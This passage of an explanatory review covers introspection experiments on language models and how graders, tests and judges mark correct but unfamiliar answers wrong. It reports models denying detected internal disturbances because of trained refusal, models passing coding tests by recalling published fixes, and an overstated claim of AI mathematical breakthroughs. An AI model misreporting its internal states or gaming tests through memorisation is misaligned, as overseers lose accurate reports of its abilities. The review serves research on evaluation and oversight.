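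The model learned to discriminate when training compared the preferred answers with the rejected ones, but not when it was trained on the preferred answers alone. The subject of the data mattered little. Training on any one subject gave some discrimination, and leaving any one out did not remove it. None of this training was about injected thoughts, so the ability seems to be a by-product. Macar and colleagues don't know why comparing answers has this effect.

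The negative figures look odd, because a model that can't detect injections should score about zero. They may come from the grading, since strong injections can garble a model's text and the judge counted garbled replies as failures to detect.

### Refusal training holds back the report

Macar and colleagues suspected that training models to refuse also teaches them to deny having internal states. Earlier research had found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations, and that removing it makes the model refuse much less. When they removed this direction from Gemma, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. The share of trials in which the model both detected and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Results were similar in four other models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

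This could mean that the model had the information all along but had a high threshold for saying yes. Suppose each trial gives the model an internal score for how odd its state is, and the model says yes when the score passes a threshold. Scores vary between trials along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and an injection raises their average from 0 to 1.8. A threshold of 1.45 would produce about 64% detection and 7% false positives, close to the results without the refusal direction. A threshold of 3.05 would produce about 11% detection and 0.1% false positives, close to the original results. A lower threshold alone could therefore explain the measured change, although the signal may also have improved. Lowering the threshold would not have helped the base model, which already said yes often but had no usable signal.

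The less reluctant model's false positive rate of 7.3% also makes its yes answers unreliable when injections are rare. About 90% of those answers are correct if half of all trials contain an injection, but only about 8% are correct if one trial in a hundred does.

The team got a larger improvement by training a bias vector, a list of numbers that they added to the activations at one layer on every trial. They trained it on 8,000 examples covering 400 concepts, with the correct reply for each example, and tested it on 100 other concepts. Detection rose by 75 percentage points with no false positives, and the rate of both detecting and naming the concept rose by 55 points.

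The refusal result is better evidence of a hidden ability than the bias vector result, because removing a direction gives the model no examples of the task, while the bias vector was trained on thousands. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) excludes fine-tuned models because such training may install a mechanism for the task instead of revealing a general capacity. However, a single vector has little room for a new mechanism. Macar and colleagues also found that the vector helped even when they injected the concept at a later layer than the vector's own, and that mostly the same layers mattered with and without it. They conclude that the vector mainly made the model more assertive in its reports.

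### The circuit behind the default "No"

To see how Gemma arrives at its answer, Macar and colleagues used transcoders, tools that break down part of a layer's computation into many separate features, each active only for certain patterns. They selected the 200 features that most strongly pushed the model towards answering "No" and called them gates. Many gates are active in ordinary text just before or during a negative answer to a question.

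The most influential gate, in layer 45 of 62, is most active when nothing has disturbed the model. Its activity drops as the injection gets stronger, whether the researchers add the pattern or subtract it. The gate responds to a very large number of weaker features, which the team calls evidence carriers. These are concentrated in the layers just after the injection, and each responds to certain kinds of disturbance. Some are specific, such as features for geological terms that become active when the concept is granite. Others seem general, such as features for interjections. Together they reduce the gates' activity, and when it falls low enough, the model's answer changes from the default "No" to a report of an injected thought.

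Several experiments support this account. When the team reset the gates to their undisturbed level during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' activity from trials with an injection into trials without one, the model reported an injected thought up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the main gate.

The model's ability to identify the concept depends much less on the gates. The researchers tested this by starting the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought and letting it fill in the concept. The model named the right concept 57.7% of the time normally and 46.2% of the time with the gates reset. A model can therefore hold information about the concept even when it answers by default that nothing happened.

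The team compared the main gate in three versions of Gemma. Its activity dropped clearly under injection in the tuned model, with or without the refusal direction, but the drop was much weaker in the base model. Post-training therefore seems to have developed the gate, which is separate from the refusal mechanism. The default "No" also limits false positives, because the model says no until enough evidence builds up. The base model had no such default and reported injected thoughts four times in ten when there were none.

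Post-training created most of this ability through preference training, but it also kept much of it out of the model's answers through the refusal mechanism. Testing only the base model would have missed the ability, and testing only the ordinary assistant would have revealed about a sixth of it. The version that showed most of it without practice on the task was a fully post-trained model with one mechanism weakened, which makes it resemble a helpful-only model.

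The account of the circuit comes from one model, chosen partly because researchers had already published transcoders for it. Other models may perform the same function in another way.

### A signal that fades before the answer

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found signs of a hidden ability without changing the model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept only while the model processed an early message and a fixed reply, then removed it and asked whether the model had detected an injected thought. The text was identical with and without the injection, so the model could detect the injection only from the stored results of its earlier processing, which language models reuse when they process later text.

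The team measured the probability that the model assigned to "yes" instead of collecting answers. It was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. A tester would need to sample about 20,000 answers in each condition to tell those two rates apart.

The researchers then added a background document to the first message. It explained how information from earlier processing reaches later steps, argued that models can therefore introspect in principle, and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" under injection rose to 39.9%, while the false positive rate rose only to 0.8%. Other documents of similar length, including filler text in Latin, a cheerful piece about gardening and a history of introspection in psychology, helped much less with this question.

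A lower threshold can't easily explain this result. In the bell-curve illustration, a signal strong enough to give 39.9% detection with 0.8% false positives would still give about 23% detection if the threshold rose until false positives fell to 0.2%. The actual detection rate without the document was 0.3%. The comparison is rough because these are average probabilities over several concepts, but it suggests that the document changed how much of the signal reached the answer.

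To trace the signal through the model, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens. A model normally turns the activations from its last layer into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer, which gives a provisional answer. In Qwen's 64 layers, the difference between trials with and without an injection appeared around layer 48 and was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" under injection approached 100%. The difference then shrank sharply in the last two or three layers.

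Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, saw something similar in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In trials where the model denied noticing an injection, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times its level without an injection. Injections lowered this ratio for unrelated questions whose answer was obviously "no", so the rise was not a general push towards "yes".

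The logit lens can mislead because it applies the model's final conversion, which is designed for the last layer, to earlier layers, where it may be inaccurate. A late drop could also come from later layers correcting a poor early guess rather than suppressing something true. Here the researchers know that the early "yes" was right on trials with an injection, so suppression is a fair description of the effect, whatever its cause.

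Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer three explanations, none of which they tested. People who rate answers may have penalised claims of unusual abilities. The denials may instead come from pretraining, because human text contains few examples of an AI that correctly reports on its own activations. Or the question may be so unusual that the model defaults to a cautious "no". The results from Gemma favour the first explanation, but nobody has shown that the same mechanism causes the fading in Qwen. Running this test on Qwen's base model would help distinguish between the explanations.

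### When a helpful prompt misleads

The effect of the background document varied by model. The table gives accuracy for the question about an injected thought, averaged over trials with and without an injection, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | No document | Document on AI introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

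Llama did well without help but worse than chance with the document, because its false positive rate rose to 97%. Its accuracy implies that it answered yes in only about 73% of trials with an injection, so it reported injected thoughts more often when there were none. A document that argues for an ability can apparently lead a model to claim it. Testing Llama only on trials with an injection would have shown a high detection rate and made it seem that the document had revealed a hidden skill.

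Any of the five documents brought Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy to between 79% and 94%, so the subject of the document hardly mattered. Singh and colleagues had found that this model almost never reported an injection in their setup. Both results may be right, since the tests differed, but together they show that failure on one prompt is weak evidence about what a model can do.

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did best when the question was vague. The researchers told it only that they could make a concept more salient, and asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" at that moment. Accuracy ranged from 68% to 84%, and the highest score came with the meaningless Latin filler. When the researchers correctly described the injection, accuracy was 42% to 70%. It was about the same when they wrongly said they had fine-tuned the model, so the model probably couldn't tell what kind of change they had made.

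The vague question may avoid triggering a trained denial, since it doesn't ask the model to claim that it can inspect its own activity. It may also be easier, because a model with a concept planted in its activations could say that the concept seems prominent without noticing that anyone had interfered. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The 84% therefore can't count as evidence that the model can notice the interference itself.

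### What the models may be noticing

Singh and colleagues object that a model could pass these tests by noticing that something is odd, without any particular access to its internal activity. If each trial contains either an injection or nothing, both explanations predict the same answers, because the injection is the only odd thing to notice. To separate the explanations, the researchers added a "gaslight condition", in which they left the activations alone but gave the model a long series of instructions in the prompt saying that it was obsessed with a concept and had to relate everything to it.

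Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in 10.9% of trials with a real injection, 48.5% of gaslight trials, and none of the ordinary control trials. Its false positive rate therefore depends on whether the researchers measured it on the gaslight trials or the ordinary controls.

The team also gave models three possible answers: an injection, a manipulated prompt or no change. In one version, Llama 3.1 70B answered "injection" for 40% of real injections and "manipulated prompt" for 38%. Singh and colleagues conclude that a general sensitivity to irregularity is enough to explain such reports. They don't claim that models lack introspection, and they expect that training could teach a model to tell the two kinds of change apart.

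Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that a manipulated prompt also changes a model's activations, so a model that mistakes such a prompt for an injection may have noticed a real change in its state and been wrong about the cause. They acknowledge that they haven't tested whether the signal in Qwen can distinguish manipulated prompts from injections. Lindsey found some evidence that models can make this distinction. The Claude models he tested could copy out a sentence correctly while also reporting a concept he had injected over the same words, which requires them to separate text from injected activity to some extent. But that task was easier than working out which of the two had caused something odd, because the models knew that both were present.

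Singh and colleagues also set a higher standard for introspection, arguing that a model must represent its own internal state as a state. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size, which could be very accurate without involving any self-monitoring in that sense. The gates in Gemma might be a more complicated version of such a rule. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues say they don't claim to have met the higher standard.

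Lederman and Mahowald accept that models detect injections but doubt that the models know which concept was injected. In tests with 821 concepts, Qwen3-235B detected between 3.6% and 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, but identified the concept in at most 13.9%. Its wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept, and 74.8% of the 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple".

They suspect that the correct guesses come from steering, which makes a model more likely to say the word whether or not it has recognised anything. The timing supports this, since wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones took from 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began its reply, detection stayed almost the same, but the model mentioned the right concept less often for injections at later layers.

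Lederman and Mahowald also asked the steered models other questions whose correct answer was "no". At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. The researchers therefore focused on layers where it mostly reported injections into itself. Even there, at one setting, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than that, so a general tendency to say yes explains some but not all of the detections. The researchers found no false positives, but they ran only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, which is compatible with true rates of up to about 10% and 6%.

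The test on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B avoids part of this objection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the pattern before they asked about the concept, and the model had to answer with the concept's number in a shuffled list of nine. A tendency to say "music" wouldn't help it choose the right number. They measured success as mutual information, or how much the answer reduces uncertainty about the injected concept. Perfect answers would give 3.17 bits. With the document on introspection, the provisional answers at layer 62 gave 1.05 bits, about as much as narrowing nine equally likely concepts down to four. The model almost always recognised programming but almost never recognised cats or bread.

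In response to evidence of this kind, Lederman and Mahowald argue that the effects of an injection may persist in a model without the model recognising them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit on the evidence, and one of their own results supports the point. The information about the concept was highest with a prompt under which the model detected injections no better than chance.

Tuned models carry a signal that something has disturbed them, but they often answer that nothing has. The objections leave this narrower finding mostly intact, though they make it uncertain how much self-knowledge is involved. It would be useful to run the gaslight test on the version of Gemma without its refusal direction. If its reports of injected thoughts rose as much for manipulated prompts as for real injections, the hidden ability would be a general ability to notice irregularities.

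### What a probe can find

The same tools can search for other kinds of hidden knowledge, which researchers call latent knowledge. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum of the activations and checks whether it passes a threshold. Unlike the logit lens, which uses the model's own final conversion into words, a probe learns a new conversion, so it can find information that the model never puts into words. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite 2023 work by Burns and colleagues, who extracted answers from activations more accurately than by asking the model directly.

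A tester could use a probe on the counting proof that there are infinitely many primes. The tester gives the model many valid proofs and many flawed ones, and trains the probe to tell them apart using the model's activations. If the probe can also tell new proofs apart, but the model labels the valid ones wrong, the activations contain information that the model's verdict doesn't reflect.

However, that information may come straight from the text. Singh and colleagues re-examined a study in which Llama 3.1 8B seemed to show self-knowledge by learning to predict labels that researchers had derived from its own activations. Probes given only the model's initial representation of the words, before any layer had processed them, predicted the labels at least as well. In another study, Llama 3 70B had to predict how strongly it held two competing beliefs, such as whether the capital of France is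 Paris or Rome. It chose the right one of three categories 46% of the time, while a probe given only the initial representations of "France" and "Rome" was right 50% of the time. In the example about primes, the probe might just learn that the flawed proofs are shorter.

A probe can also learn patterns that aren't there. If each example supplies thousands of numbers and there are only a few hundred examples, some combination of weights will fit almost any labels. Testers should therefore use examples the probe has never seen and compare the result with that of a probe trained on the text alone. They can also shuffle the labels, which should remove most of the probe's success. Singh and colleagues applied a version of this check to the first study. When they shuffled the labels before deriving the measure that the model had to predict, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would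 reach by always giving the more common answer.

A model may contain reliable information without using it. To check, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes, as Macar and colleagues did with the gates. Such an experiment can show that the model uses the information, but not that it could use it for every related task. For example, a model might use signs of a flaw to predict that the next sentence will be a correction and still be unable to write a valid proof.

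### Comparing a model before and after tuning

Researchers can apply the same probe or lens to a base model and its tuned version. If the tuned version rarely or never shows an ability, this comparison can help them decide where to look next.

| Signal in the base model | Signal in the tuned model | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Tuning may have hidden the ability |
| Present | Absent | Tuning may have removed the information or moved it |
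| Absent | Present | Post-training created the signal, and something limits its use |
| Absent | Absent | The model may never have had the ability, or the method may have missed it |

Gemma's ability to detect injections belongs in the third row, which is easy to overlook if one assumes that tuning only hides what a base model can do.

Showing that a network lacks some information is harder than showing that it has it. Tuning can change how a network stores information, so a probe trained on the base model may fail on the tuned one even when the information is still there. Training a new probe on each version reduces this problem but doesn't solve it, because a simple probe will miss information that the network holds in a complicated form.

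A capability also requires the model itself to succeed with reasonable prompting or light training, so a signal that researchers can decode is not enough. A probe does part of the decoding, and ordinary users never see its output. For detection, researchers later got correct reports from the models themselves, by giving Qwen a document and by weakening refusal in Gemma. Identification in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B hasn't reached that point. The logit lens can often recover the concept from layer 62, but much of that information is gone by the last layer, so simply asking the model usually won't reveal it.

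## How graders mark correct but unfamiliar answers wrong

A model can also give a correct answer openly and still score zero because the grader expected a different one. For example, a user might ask for a program that finds a factor of a whole number, excluding 1 and the number itself. For 91, most programmers would try 2, 3, 5 and 7 in turn and stop at 7. A model might instead use Pierre de Fermat's method, which looks for two squares whose difference is 91. Since 91 = 10² − 3² = (10 − 3)(10 + 3), the factors are 7 and 13, and the program returns 13.

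Suppose a model is asked for a factor of 91 and answers 13, which is correct because 7 × 13 = 91. If the answer key has only 7, a grader that compares answers will reject 13, and so will an automated test written to expect 7. A human rater who is short of time may see squares in the working where they expected division and assume a mistake. A language model acting as judge may do the same, especially if its instructions include the usual solution. A test that checks whether the returned number divides 91 evenly would accept both 7 and 13 and reject 9.

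### Chess moves and answer keys

In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) graded the same models by an answer key and by the quality of their moves. They took 1,118 puzzles from the chess site Lichess and tested the models on half of them. A model received each position with a list of the legal moves and solved a puzzle only if it chose the reference move at every step. This rule is strict for long puzzles, since a model that finds the reference move 80% of the time would solve only about a third of five-move puzzles.

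The team also measured regret with Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player:

regret = E(best move) − E(chosen move)

E is Stockfish's evaluation after a move, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). A move as good as the best one has a regret of zero, even if it isn't the reference move. On puzzles of three to five moves, median regret ranked five models in the same order as matches with the answer key did. The two measures agreed again after the team improved the models' prompts.

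The answer key did little harm to the ranking, probably because a good puzzle has one move that is clearly best. In an ordinary position, several moves may be about equally good. In short games against Stockfish from standard openings, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had a median regret of 3 centipawns per move. A grader that accepted only Stockfish's first choice would probably have failed many moves that were almost as good.

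A few missed checkmates or illegal moves can dominate average regret, because each can add 200,000 centipawns, while a queen is worth about 900. Stockfish searched only to a fixed depth in these tests, so it could undervalue a move whose benefit comes much later.

Playing a game to the end gets around that limit. In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to professional commentators. AlphaGo estimated that a human player had about a one in ten thousand chance of choosing it. AlphaGo won that game, and won the match four games to one. A win doesn't prove that any particular move was good, since players often win despite mistakes. AlphaGo also made several strange moves in the one game it lost, and those were bad.

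The evidence is stronger when experts learn from the odd moves. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues searched the activations of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, for patterns linked to its choice of moves. They kept those that seemed absent from human games and that a second network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often the second time. However, there were only four players, and practice could explain some of the gain. Their answers were also scored against AlphaZero's own moves, which is reasonable only because its play had already shown it to be much stronger than any grandmaster.

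### Tests that reject working programs

Programmers check code with test suites, which should judge a program by what it does. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows how often they fail to do this. Each SWE-bench problem comes from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code without seeing the tests. Some tests fail until the problem is fixed, others check that the rest of the program still works, and the model's change must pass them all.

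OpenAI had already tried to remove unfair problems in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the company kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. For the audit published in February 2026, it examined the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

| Flaw | Share of the 138 audited problems | Number of problems | Share of all 500 |
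|---|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct solution doesn't need | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Tests check features the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

The 59.4% figure covers only the problems OpenAI chose as most likely to have bad tests. The other 362 problems have tests that o3 could pass, but these may still reject some correct solutions, so the last column is a minimum.

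The first row is the closest match to the program that returns 13. In one problem, users of a tool that draws diagrams of code wanted the diagrams to show the types programmers had written in the code. The original programmer's fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. The problem description doesn't mention this function, so a solution that draws the right diagram using a function with a different name fails before the tests run. A test that ran the tool on the example in the report and checked the diagram for the type would accept either version.

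In the second row, the model does what the description requires but fails for omitting something the description doesn't require. One task came from a fix for three bugs in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The description covers only one of the bugs, but the tests check all three. Models often fixed that bug and failed on the other two.

These flaws partly explain why progress had slowed. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%.

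Models can pass a flawed test if they remember the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some original fixes from memory. A narrow test therefore favors models that recall the published fix, because a model that works out its own fix probably won't use the expected names.

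OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. According to the news site NeuronFeed, the company later audited that one too and found serious flaws in about 30% of its 731 public tasks. Overly strict tests were again among the causes. Neither audit is evidence that most programs that fail coding tests are actually correct. A bad test makes a failing score uninformative for that problem, but the model's program may still be wrong.

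### Readers who judge by appearance

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, largely written by an unreleased model. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes in Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse* that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems incomprehensible and, as a journal editor, would have put it straight in the bin.

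Neither mathematician claimed to find an error in these papers. Deleting unreadable proofs from strangers is sensible when nearly all of them are wrong, because checking one can take weeks. But when the source is usually right, a reader who does this throws out mostly correct proofs, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of OpenAI's results to turn out correct or fixable. Readers who cannot follow a proof have to rely on what they know about its source, and they know very little about a new kind of author.

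Raters of everyday chatbot answers face a milder version of this problem, since they may vote for the longer or tidier answer without checking either. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and pick one, introduced a correction in 2024. It fits a formula of this kind to the votes:

P(A beats B) = σ( s_A − s_B + w · (z_A − z_B) )

As in a reward model, σ turns a number into a probability. The term s is each model's strength, z lists features of each answer, such as length and use of headings, lists and bold text, and w measures how much voters respond to those features. If A wins 62% of votes against B, the total inside the brackets is about 0.5. If style accounts for 0.3 of that, the remaining 0.2 means A would win about 55% of votes if both answers had the same style.

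The correction can remove credit a model deserved, because a longer answer is sometimes longer for good reason. It also adjusts only for the features on its list, such as length and bold text, so if a rater marks down Fermat's method because they have never seen it, the error remains in the adjusted ranking.

### Models as judges

Developers increasingly use one model to grade another because human experts are slow and expensive. *Rectify Evaluation Preference* and the work of Fein and colleagues suggest that such graders tend to mark down solutions that they find hard to predict or that open by expressing doubt. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) adds that model judges tend to favour models similar to themselves. An unusual solution from a model unlike the grader could therefore be marked down for both reasons.

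Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own released models, about the new manuscripts. It described at least one of the prominent results as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. The result's correctness is unsettled, so the model may have rejected correct but unfamiliar work, or it may have been right. Recommending an audit was sensible either way.

A high overall accuracy can hide this kind of error. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 2% of valid textbook proofs and 30% of valid proofs that use a rare method. If one valid proof in ten uses a rare method, the judge wrongly rejects 4.8% of valid proofs overall. A developer who sees only that the judge accepts about 95% of valid proofs would probably be satisfied. To detect the problem, testers need a set of solutions that someone has already checked, and they need to score the unusual ones separately. The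 set should include flawed solutions that use common and rare methods, because otherwise a judge that accepts everything would get a perfect score.

### Two ways to hold a model to a human standard

Many of these errors rest on the assumption that a competent answer will look like a competent person's answer. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) identify five such assumptions in research on language models, including that models should be evaluated on tests made for people and that they must reason in natural language.

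Millière and Rathkopf describe two forms of the resulting bias. Mechanistic chauvinism can lead people to dismiss a right answer because the method isn't human. Auxiliary oversight means treating every failure on a test as proof that the model lacks the competence, and overlooking an obstacle that has little to do with that competence.

Unfair comparisons with people can hide what a model can do. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences than the first study used.

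A model may also have too little computation to reach the answer. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat part of its internal processing as many times as the tester likes. The model had to complete a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in mason jars and needs larger jars because something was too big. With the same parameters throughout, it favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more.

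The third obstacle arises inside the network. Researchers who trained small networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, found that a network could develop a general method and still do badly on new sums because answers it had memorised interfered. Its scores rose once further training had removed those answers, so earlier tests would have shown only its failures.

Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start from human abilities, but they treat these as a guide to what to look for and leave open whether a model could have the same competence through a different process. This could answer a critic who says that human thought is the natural yardstick because it is the only clear example of intelligence that uses language.

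### When charity goes too far

It is hard to tell whether a model failed because it lacks an ability or because something got in the way, since one can imagine an obstacle behind any failure. A dispute about letter puzzles is an example. Webb and colleagues found that models match or beat average people at puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet and took the resulting drop in the models' scores as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which the models do badly without a tool.

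The reply is useful because it can be tested. If counting is the obstacle, a model that can run a short program to count should recover most of its score, and if it doesn't, the explanation is probably wrong. Graders should not excuse a failed answer because of an explanation that predicts nothing. Finding a promising mechanism inside a network doesn't settle the question either, because the network may barely use it. Millière and Rathkopf see a risk that researchers doing such work will project human abilities onto models.

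Graders can credit a model with the wrong ability even when its answer is correct. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Kevin Weil, an OpenAI manager, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there only means he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Even a perfect check of the proofs would not have caught the mistake, because the solutions were real. Finding them was useful, but it showed skill at searching the literature rather than at proving new theorems.

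### Proofs that a computer can check

For proofs, the strongest verifier is a language such as Lean, in which a mathematician or a model writes every step precisely enough for a computer to check. To check a proof that there are infinitely many primes, one first states formally that for every whole number n, there is a prime larger than n. Euclid's proof and Erdős's counting proof can both pass if every step follows from the ones before it, even if the second surprises a reader.

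noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out several things that Lean's core checker leaves to people. An author may add an axiom that assumes what needed proving, or mark a gap with the word "sorry", which lets Lean accept the rest provisionally. The formal statement may also differ from the one people care about. If someone typed "larger than or equal to n" and forgot to require a prime, the proof would be trivial and perfectly valid. Someone still has to read the statement, though this is much less work than reading a long proof.

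OpenAI has used Lean for only some of the results in its recent mathematical releases. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a model formalised all ten results the company published in August 2026. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that for the much larger October release, the company posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and sorted the papers into 372 families of related results. Most results came from a fixed procedure that used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro-level computing per result.

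About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to the repository. If each family has one main result, roughly 216 lack one. Sutherland expects some of these unformalised proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and OpenAI acknowledges that some could have problems.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* notes that OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. The three withdrawals out of 722 reflect only the errors that people found quickly, in papers that many readers struggle to follow, so the final error rate could be several times higher.

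A missing Lean proof is only weak evidence that a result is wrong, because translating a proof into Lean can be hard even when the argument is sound. Mathematicians still rely on expert readers to check many results. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of its attempts at ten research problems is hard to establish without expert review.

A Lean proof can also verify a result without verifying the paper that comes with it. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, along with a Lean version. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, compared the two. In OpenAI's paper, one lemma (a supporting result) claims a stronger estimate than the Lean code proves, so the code doesn't guarantee that the written argument is correct.

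The mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Lean proof matters most for judging whether a model can solve the problem, provided that it formally states the right problem. Mathematicians who want to learn the method need the paper more, and nobody has checked the paper in the same way.

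In late October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework underlying much of particle physics. Outsiders could not check the 1,147-page proof because the company kept it private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The claim may be true, but it does not yet belong with the examples of unfamiliar work that a verifier has confirmed.

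### Tasks with no verifier

Most requests to assistants have no automatic checker like Lean. No program can determine whether a poem is good, a joke is funny, or advice suits the person who asked for it. The same is true of interpretations of novels, ethical arguments, and judgements about which research questions matter. Even in mathematics, a proof checker cannot determine whether a theorem is interesting or an explanation is clear.

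Other tasks can be checked only partly or after a delay. A grader can confirm that the cases cited in a legal brief exist and contain the quoted words, but this doesn't show whether the argument would persuade a court. An experiment can test a proposed drug, but it may take years. A forecast resolves eventually, though a single success could be luck, and a business plan may succeed or fail for reasons its author could not have foreseen.

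For professional work, OpenAI points to GDPval, a benchmark in which experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole. Reviewers can accept solutions that a fixed test would miss, but they can also reject a method because it is new to them. Testers can reduce that risk by hiding whether a person or a model wrote the work, asking reviewers to name a specific error before marking anything wrong, and sending disputed cases to a second group. If the second group also finds no error but dislikes the work, the dispute is probably about taste, and the score cannot show whether the model has an unusual talent.

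## Finding rare abilities with prompts and repeated sampling

A tester who suspects that tuning has made a correct answer rare can ask the same question many more times. As before, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts, each with probability p, is

1 − (1 − p)^k

In the example about primes, tuning cut the share of counting proofs from 10% to about 0.14%. A tester who sampled ten attempts would see at least one counting proof 65% of the time before tuning and 1.4% of the time after it. For a 95% chance of seeing one, the tester would need 29 attempts with the base model and about 2,200 with the tuned one.

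### Interpreting a run of failures

Suppose 100 attempts produce no counting proof. A model that writes the proof 3% of the time would still fail all 100 attempts in about one test in twenty, so the tester can't confidently rule out a rate near 3%. As a rule of thumb, if all n attempts fail, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The proof could be twenty times as common as in the example and still not appear in 100 attempts.

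The formula also requires independent attempts. Each one should start a new conversation, since a model that can see its earlier answers may copy or avoid them. The sampling settings should also allow variation, because a model that always picks its most likely next token will give the same answer every time.

Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be sampled. In the example, tuning cubed the probabilities, so if a single token decided between the two proofs, a temperature of 3 would exactly undo the change and bring the counting proof back to 10%. But the same setting would also flatten the probabilities for every other word choice, and the proof would probably turn to nonsense within a few lines. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) examines why the usual sampling rules often fail to recover meaningful variety, and notes that a high diversity score is misleading when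 many of the outputs are poor.

Repeated sampling is poor evidence of ability when there are few possible answers, because a model can get them right by guessing. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses at random will get 94% of the questions right at least once in ten attempts. Even on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a model that guesses at random has a 64% chance of getting a question right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

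A long proof is almost impossible to produce by guessing, but the tester still has to recognise it among thousands of other answers. In 2,200 attempts, the tuned model would write about three counting proofs. A grader that mistakes 1% of the other answers for valid counting proofs would flag about 22 of those as well, so only about one flagged answer in eight would be real. Without a reliable verifier, more attempts would also produce more false finds.

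### Asking for several answers at once

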